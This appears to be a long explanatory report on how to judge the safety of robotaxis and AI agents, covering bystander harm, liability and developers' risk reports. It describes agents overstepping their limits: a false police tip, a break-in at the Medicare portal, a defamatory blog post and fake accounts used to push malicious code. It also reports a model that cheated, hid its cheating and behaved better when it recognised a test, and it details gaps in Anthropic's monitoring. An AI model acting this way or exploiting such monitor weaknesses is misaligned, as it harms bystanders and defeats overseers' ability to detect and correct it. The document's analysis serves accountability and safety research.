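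Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus recall or in these closed-lane incidents, so neither problem appears in its crash rates. A car that keeps passing stopped school buses could eventually kill a child, even if it hits no one the first 19 times. Regulators need reports of dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, particularly because every car in the fleet can share the same fault.

### Riders, drivers and other people on the road

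Californians took about 1.53 million Waymo rides in September 2026, or 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That shows people rely on the cars, but not that riding made them more trusting, since people who already trusted the cars were more likely to ride. Testing that would mean asking the same people how much they trust the cars before and after their first rides. Trust can also fall quickly. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Cruise's and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

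A rider's own experience is poor evidence of safety. Someone who takes 200 uneventful trips of five miles has covered 1,000 miles, over which an average human driver would have about a 0.4% chance of an injury crash. She can learn from these trips that the car brakes smoothly and finds her address, but she needs the record of the whole fleet to learn whether it is safer than a human driver.

For people who can't drive because of blindness, epilepsy or age, a driverless taxi can offer a private ride that doesn't depend on a driver's goodwill. But it can't fold a wheelchair or walk a frail passenger to the door, so some of these people will still need a human driver.

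Those drivers may lose work. If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day, 51,000 rides are a day's work for about 2,550 drivers. The actual loss is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. The Teamsters (2026), a drivers' union, have sued California over its rules for testing driverless trucks, arguing that the state failed to study the dangers of vehicles up to 16 times heavier than a robotaxi.

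The cars also add traffic. Hubbard reports that they drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Even if each passenger mile takes two Waymo miles, the cars have about 64% fewer injury crashes per passenger mile than people driving themselves. Crash rates also leave out delays, such as an ambulance stuck behind a stopped taxi. Under California's new rules, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and officials can order the cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also cite the company for its cars' traffic violations.

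### How far the comparison with software agents goes

Driving safety is unusually easy to measure. One mile on a city street is roughly comparable to another, injury crashes are hard to miss, and the law requires companies to report them. Millions of people also drive, so there is a human record to compare against. An AI personal assistant's work has no unit like the mile. Reading a newsletter and sending the user's address to a stranger might each count as one action. Many of the assistant's mistakes go unnoticed, and no general rule requires its maker to report them.

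Frequent updates are a problem for both driverless taxis and software agents. Waymo combines miles from many software releases because separate releases would have too few miles for firm conclusions, so the average might not reveal a bad release. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes, ten million miles would add only about seven crashes to the roughly 180 already on record. Waymo responds that it tests every release before using it, so the long record is partly evidence about its testing. The record of a company that sells software agents could also be evidence about its testing, but new taxi software still has to do the same job, while a new model for a general agent may come with new tools and tasks.

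The freeway ban shows that a good record on one kind of road may not carry over to another. The cars had driven well over a hundred million miles on city streets, but that had not shown how they would handle a closed freeway lane. Software agents likewise need separate evidence for each kind of task, and whoever grants permission should be able to withdraw it for one task without withdrawing it for the others.

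Regulators can measure narrow agents such as Doctronic's in much the same way as taxis. The maker of a general agent could start by publishing how many tasks of each kind the agent has attempted, because a count of failures means little without that number. Even robotaxi companies don't have to publish the equivalent figure, their mileage. The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which releases its mileage voluntarily, and it wants the government to require every company to do so.

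## People affected by agents they never chose

A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi never agreed to share the street with it, but she knows what hit her, she can read the company's name on the door, and the company has to report the crash. Bystanders to software agents often have none of these advantages. They may not know that an agent acted, since a form or an email from an agent looks like one from a person. The person or company using an agent can narrow its permissions, give it a separate bank account or stop using it, but a bystander can't limit the agent or opt out of its effects.

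Bystanders also have little influence over developers. A shopper who receives 72 unwanted eggs may switch to another agent, which gives the developer a reason to prevent the mistake. The strangers who got false invoices from Qwen 3.8 weren't using the agent, so they couldn't switch to another, and advice about when to trust an agent wouldn't have helped them.

### A false tip about a murder

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating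 accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

Making a false witness statement doesn't delete anything, so a model could easily conclude that the instructions allowed it. Read-only access would have prevented the tip.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after the company discovered it. They then found it in the site's records, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The police called the delay unacceptable and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

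Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is true of the tip only because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. Without the filter, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned a man who lived nearby and fitted the description. He would have had no way to find out that the witness was software.

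### The Medicare statistics portal

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

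OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

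Nothing in the government emails suggests that anyone in Australia had noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had documented it internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

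Albanese then made the breach public, ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The delay created another risk, because a criminal could have used the same flaw before Services Australia knew to fix it. Security researchers who find a flaw often give the owner about 90 days to repair it before they publish. Nearly that long passed before Services Australia heard of this one.

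### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project's maintainers want a human to answer for each contribution and had set this easy task aside for newcomers. The agent looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of guarding his position out of insecurity. Shambaugh describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

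He found the post quickly because the agent linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code. He replied in public, and the agent posted an apology. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. A less experienced writer, or someone whose future employer found only the accusation, might have fared worse.

Shambaugh couldn't find out who ran the agent. About a week later, its operator wrote to him anonymously, called the project a social experiment and denied telling the agent to write the post. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Its standing instructions were to hold strong opinions and not to back down. If the operator's account is true, nobody ordered the attack, but whoever wrote those instructions made it more likely.

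The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. This time he knew whom to contact, and the site retracted its article within days.

### How long the affected people waited

| | False police tip | Medicare portal | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June | February |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, after 72 days | OpenAI, after at most 54 days | Shambaugh, almost at once |
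| When the responsible party made contact | 9 days after noticing | At least 29 days after noticing | About a week later, anonymously |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days | About a week |

The police and Services Australia learned of the first two incidents only because the companies reviewed their records and reported what they found. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved in its cases, but it doesn't publicly name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed, but it means outsiders have to take the company's word that the impact was minimal.

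### What it would take to trace an agent

A driver who damages a parked car and leaves can often be found, because a registry links the car's number plate to an owner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar identifiers to accompany an agent's actions, as well as activity logs and real-time monitoring.

In Web Bot Auth, one version for websites, the agent adds a digital signature, like those in AP2, to each request. The website checks the signature against a key that the company behind the agent has published. The police site could then have rejected the form or labelled it as coming from Anthropic's software.

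An identifier is of little use without a record linking it to someone responsible. MJ Rathbun had a name and an account on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work. GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for an automated account, but that person only has to provide an email address, which doesn't have to reveal who they are.

Bystanders also need a contact who can stop the agent. Shambaugh could argue with MJ Rathbun in public, but he couldn't reach anyone able to switch it off. Emergency officials in California have such a contact for driverless taxis. A blog post rarely needs a response within seconds, but an agent sending false invoices might do a lot of damage in a day.

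Finally, someone must be required to tell the people affected. Most existing duties are to report to governments instead. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover a false tip in a spam folder. In October the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), but a report to Washington would not by itself have alerted Services Australia.

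A strict deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would also leave most of the delay in place. Even if Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip, the police would have waited 72 days instead of 81. Medicare would have waited up to 54 days instead of 83. Companies would also have to check much sooner what their agents have done on other people's systems. Checking billions of runs is a large job, but a company can start with the few kinds of action that most affect outsiders, such as submitting a form or getting past an access control.

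### Agent identifiers in 2026, and the privacy objection

Most agent identifiers are voluntary, and they cover only some agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, took up the method that year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and asked for comments on how to identify agents. The card networks' registration systems cover only agents that shop, and the AI AGENT Act is still a bill.

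Signing a commercial product also doesn't cover agents inside the developer's laboratory, unless the developer applies the same rule there. The agents in the police and Medicare incidents were doing work for the companies themselves, not for customers.

The main objection to identifiers is that they could expose the people who use agents. If a woman's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine its visits to a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a job board into a profile of her. A registry that links every agent to a named person would attract hackers and governments. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone reporting an employer's crime, might have to give up using agents.

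Careful design can address much of this. The identifier can name the company that runs the agent instead of the customer, as a signature under Web Bot Auth does. The company can keep the record linking the agent to the customer and reveal it only under a court order. An agent can also use a different identifier on each website, which makes its visits harder to link together. An identification rule could apply only when an agent publishes, pays or submits something, so people could still read anonymously.

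These answers don't work as well for OpenClaw, because there may be no company between the agent and its owner. An identifier for such an agent either points to a private person or depends on a third party willing to vouch for the owner. The owner can also leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how a large site might use that power against competitors. The case for requiring identifiers is therefore stronger for companies that run agents on a large scale than for individuals. A rule limited to those companies, which would have included Anthropic and OpenAI, would not have helped Shambaugh.

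### Who is liable to a bystander

A bystander has no contract with anyone behind the agent, so she depends on general law. Under ordinary negligence law, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. A pedestrian's injuries from being run over clearly qualify. US courts are much more reluctant to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss or distress, which are the most likely harms from an agent's bad email or blog post.

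Under a California statute in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

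Shambaugh's case shows what these laws leave out. To sue for negligence, he would first have to identify the agent's operator, who is anonymous. He would then have to show that running the agent with those instructions was careless, and that negligence law compensates people for the kind of harm an insulting post causes. Defamation law fits better, but it requires a false statement of fact, and calling someone insecure is usually an opinion.

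If a California court heard the case, the operator couldn't argue that the agent had acted by itself. The operator could still argue that nobody would expect a coding agent to attack a volunteer. That argument was plausible in February 2026, but it will be weaker for the next operator because Shambaugh's case received so much attention.

The European directive came too late for this incident, but it could apply if the same thing happened to a maintainer in Belgium next spring. Her claim would face two obstacles. First, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude the agent software. She could try suing the company that supplied the model, but she would have to show that the model was defective, not just that someone gave it bad instructions. Second, the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not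 a damaged reputation. If the attack made her ill, she could claim for medically recognised psychological harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

A bystander has the most legal protection when a known company's product, such as a driverless taxi, physically injures her, and the least when an unknown person's agent damages her reputation. Requiring platforms to keep verified contact details for automated accounts would help her find out whom to sue, but she would still need a law that covers her loss.

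### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sue where individual bystanders can't or won't. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit centres on a July break-in by about 700 OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but publicly disclosed only 27.

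An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's own disclosures support the claim that other developers have the problem, but they are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI concealed most of its incidents.

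The case is at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether any of the allegations are true. Bonta relies on two laws, one prohibiting unfair or deceptive business practices and one concerning public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. Californian cities and counties have won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, which was already in people's homes. Bonta has to persuade a court that the way a company tests software poses a comparable danger to the public.

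The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money or property and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A bystander who never paid OpenAI would have nothing to get back. The state's remaining demand is for court orders that make the company change its practices. These could help her, especially if they require OpenAI to find its agents' intrusions sooner and tell the people affected.

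## A developer's claim that its agents can be trusted, and an outside check

California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. Outsiders find such practices hard to judge because a developer holds most of the evidence about how its agents behave. Anyone who lets an agent act alone still depends on it to stay within its instructions, stop when it meets a restriction and report truthfully what it did.

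A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones nobody has tested. Suppose the dishwasher agent reaches a booking page where only the owner may accept the terms. A tester can see whether the agent stops or ticks the box itself, and can check what it tells the owner against the log of its tool calls. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, similarly rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's intended limits and how deceptive it was. It is much harder to find out what the agent would do if it thought nobody was checking.

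### What developers want their agents to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the character it tries to give the model through training. When Claude works unsupervised, it should avoid needless waiting, for instance by sending a question and working on something else in the meantime, or by making choices that a person can easily see and reverse. It should take special care before destructive steps, since that is when pausing for confirmation is most worthwhile. If it meets an obstacle such as a denied permission, it should be wary of convincing itself that the restriction doesn't apply, and it may simply report that it can't do the task. It should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching.

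OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public standard for its models, puts more weight on an explicit agreement with the user. An agent should act only within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending), and when it must stop and ask. The scope should also expire, so that the agent stops until somebody renews it.

Both documents describe the companies' aims, and both companies have reported incidents in which their models fell short of them. The documents still help outsiders, because a developer can't easily defend behaviour that its own published standard rules out.

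### The case for character and the difficulty of checking it

Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgment instead of strict rules. Rules cover only the situations their writers thought of. The instructions behind the false police tip, for example, banned logins and purchases but not forms. According to the constitution, a narrow rule can also teach a model the wrong general lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

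Rules are easier to check, however. If an agent may never spend more than $100, its payment log shows whether it obeyed. Logs can't show whether an agent is honest, since one agent may report truthfully because it values honesty and another because it expects someone to compare its report with the records. The two behave identically until the second believes nobody will look, and an absent user most needs to know what the agent will do then. The constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most serious harms.

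Permissions can stop an agent from deleting mail, whatever its character, but they can't stop it from lying in a message it is allowed to send. So a user who delegates correspondence or negotiation also needs some evidence about the agent's character.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model known only as Model 2. One of its main sections concerns misalignment, which the newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes the report as defining in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model's processing is misaligned if it could influence the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's constitution.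 Honest mistakes don't count, so accidentally adding 72 eggs to a grocery order would not be misalignment, but deliberately hiding the error from the customer probably would be.

Anthropic considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions within a government. The expected harm from each kind of misalignment is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total expected harm is low if, for every kind, at least one of these three quantities is small enough.

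| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known, because there is reason to think it exists | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, though Anthropic is less confident | Likely |

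Much of this depends on a further claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving signs. If they can't misbehave secretly, the lack of signs is good evidence that they aren't misbehaving. In Anthropic's tests, the models were bad at working through a problem without writing down their reasoning, at leaving things out of that reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated these abilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it had. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and hide them.

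Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low". In February it had said "very low", and it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz disagrees and leans toward "medium", though he notes that none of these terms has a strict definition.

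### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR published its assessment of the misalignment section on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the models probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe even if some had been inclined to.

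They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second doubt matters because passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models usually pass too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and safe models pass a test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8.6%. If they pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 1.2%.

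Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version does describe some weaknesses. Claude models read logs of other Claude models' work inside the company and pass the most worrying cases to people, who review about 50 a week. One monitor reads only a quarter of the potentially consequential coding actions it is meant to cover. According to Mowshowitz, a second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A METR staff member who tried to defeat the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

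Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff members received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. It can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the removed information could help competitors, and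 METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its conclusions. The wider access gives METR better evidence for its conclusions, but readers can check less of that evidence themselves.

Outside review can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some tests with internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. In all four incidents, Claude had been wrongly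 told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

### Why limited capability is a temporary reason

The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm gets weaker with each more capable successor, even if the successor's dispositions are exactly the same. Developers are working to make models more capable, so this limit can't carry over to the next model. Good training or strong safeguards could to some extent, although someone would still have to check.

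Greater capability can also make existing safeguards less effective. Anthropic argues in part that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would probably catch at least one of them. If monitors had a 5% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they would have about a 92% chance of catching a model that needed 50 attempts. The same monitors would have about a 23% chance of catching a more capable model that needed only five. Their chance would be lower still if that model could tell which actions they don't read.

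METR has already questioned whether Anthropic's models in July were as limited as Anthropic thought. If AI doing research doubles the pace of AI progress, Anthropic treats that as an early warning that more dangerous acceleration may follow. It said its models had not reached that threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

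METR had accepted an Anthropic conclusion before without accepting the evidence for it. In a review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It judged the risk to be very low based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

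### Models that learn what the grader wants

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can get high scores by learning to do what users want or by learning to do what the grader rewards. As long as both produce the same behaviour, developers can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned.

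To see how a model that chases rewards would behave in new situations, Anthropic trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model cheated significantly less on a coding test called ImpossibleCode when the researchers presented it as a check for cheating. In its reasoning, the model often wrote that not cheating was the desired behaviour in such a test. Before this training, it had cheated about equally often either way. The trained model would therefore have looked more honest than it was in any test it recognised as a test of honesty. According to Mowshowitz, it often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor when researchers said they would check for cheating. It still seemed well behaved where nothing suggested a grader or a reward, so a tester who looked only at such situations could have missed the problem.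 Because Anthropic created this model deliberately and it sometimes declined to cheat for no apparent reason, the results are weak evidence of how released models behave.

The same uncertainty affects tests of Anthropic's strongest models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute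 disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they noticed they were being tested. If they noticed, their good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary work.

### A model's account of itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning mentions what the model is doing. Mowshowitz warns that if a developer uses what it finds there to guide training, the model will learn to obscure its reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing that it is taking a shortcut, for example, the model might stop taking shortcuts or might only stop mentioning them. The number of admitted shortcuts would fall either way, so a developer trying to improve a model's behaviour can damage its own evidence about that behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discloses in its report that graders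 put a good deal of pressure on models' written reasoning during training.

A model's answers about itself are weaker evidence than its reasoning, because it writes them for a reader. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and both answers omitted some simple ways to switch it off. The models may not have known of any, but a model that knew and wanted to conceal it would have given the same answer.

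Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the report. Claude raised the concern that training might have taught models to do well on the alignment tests specifically. Readers can judge that criticism on its merits, whoever made it. A statement from Claude that it was trustworthy would be much weaker evidence, because readers would already have to trust Claude to believe it.

Using one model to check another reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. The scenarios were artificial, but an AI monitor that mislabels what it reads would mislead the people who depend on it.

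### What a system card can tell a user

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting the tests it ran beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. A system card can show a firm choosing a model which dangers the developer looked for, what it found and how the model compares with earlier ones. A card that describes failures in detail is more useful than one that reports only good scores.

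A system card can't show how an agent will behave with a firm's own tools, files and instructions. Another company may have built the product around the model and given it broader permissions than the developer tested. The card's conclusions about catastrophic risk are also easy to misread, because a model with a low risk of sabotaging safety research can still spend $400 when its user said $100, or promise a customer something that only the sales manager may offer.

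Independent testers can choose tasks that the developer didn't train for, make a test look like ordinary work and compare the agent's report with the records. If the developer has no veto, they can also publish bad results that it might prefer to keep private. It also matters who chooses the testers. Under Anthropic's policy, the company selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has the power to approve the selection. This is better than letting the company choose alone, but not as good as having a regulator or a customer choose.

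A firm can run a smaller test itself before it lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised. It could set up 100 trial cases with invented customers in which the agent can finish the job only by exceeding its authority, then check whether it stops and whether it says so. Even if the agent never oversteps, its true rate of overstepping in similar cases could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

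Few households could test an agent themselves, so they depend on results that others publish. Useful results would include the exact version of the agent, the permissions it had, how often it crossed a limit, who paid for the test and whether the developer could have blocked publication.

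## The human supervisor, and the proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

A household that can't test an agent can still supervise it, and many laws and company guidelines also rely on human supervision. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In 2025, Mitchell and three colleagues went further, arguing that nobody should build agents that could override human control. A year later, two of the four co-wrote a paper arguing that people supervise agents badly and get worse at it the more they use agents.

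### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* opposes only agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance, a narrower category than the title suggests. Coding agents, which write and run programs, come close to this, and companies already sell them.

The argument has four premises:

1. The more control people give an agent, the greater the risk to people.
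2. Safety failures also damage other things people value, such as privacy and security.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can get around the limits its developers set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.

To support the claim that risk grows as agents get more control, the researchers collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research. They identified 14 values that these sources appeal to and asked how greater autonomy would affect each one. For nine, including accuracy, privacy, safety and truthfulness, they concluded that risk grows with autonomy. For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they thought both risks and benefits could grow. They reasoned from examples and didn't measure how often agents fail at each level of autonomy, so the analysis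 supports a general tendency but doesn't show how quickly risk rises.

Their example of a failure that spreads is a hijacked agent. An attacker gets the agent to leak confidential information, then uses that information to damage the owner's reputation, take her money and find other people to attack. Misplaced trust makes this worse, because people give more access to an agent they wrongly believe is safe.

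The premise about code explains why the proposal opposes fully autonomous agents but not less autonomous ones. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions exist, so they can stop an agent from contacting outsiders by not giving it a function for doing so. An agent that writes its own code might create that function itself.

The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the weakest of the four. Mitchell and colleagues say in the same paper that each higher level of autonomy offers more ways to assist people, because the agent needs less guidance. They may still be right about a different claim, that partly autonomous agents have a better balance of risk and benefit.

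The proposal's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case shows the value of human judgment under good conditions, since these people were checking a single extraordinary claim and had other systems to compare it with. Someone approving an agent's two-hundredth action of the day usually has neither advantage.

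The paper also considers the case for building fully autonomous agents. Supporters say such agents could help us understand human intelligence and offset human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system like that. This restates their conclusion without answering the point about human error.

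### How supervision wears down the supervisor

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and the less she knows about what it is doing, so she is least prepared when the system fails and she is most needed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

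Suppose a woman who used to pay the household bills herself lets an agent pay them, but must approve each payment first. At first she compares every bill with the previous one. After a few hundred correct payments, she taps "approve" without reading, which is called approval fatigue. By then she no longer remembers what heating usually costs in March, so a bill for twice the correct amount looks normal to her. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, meaning that she no longer perceives and understands what is happening. If she then has to dispute the bill without the agent, she may have forgotten how. A break might cure her fatigue, and a good summary might restore her awareness, but she would need practice to recover the skill.

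Agents are harder to supervise than most earlier automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that an agent produces plans, tool calls and written reasoning faster than anyone can read them. The user also has other work to do, and the agent's report may hide a failure. Scales that describe the user as an approver give little indication of how difficult that role is.

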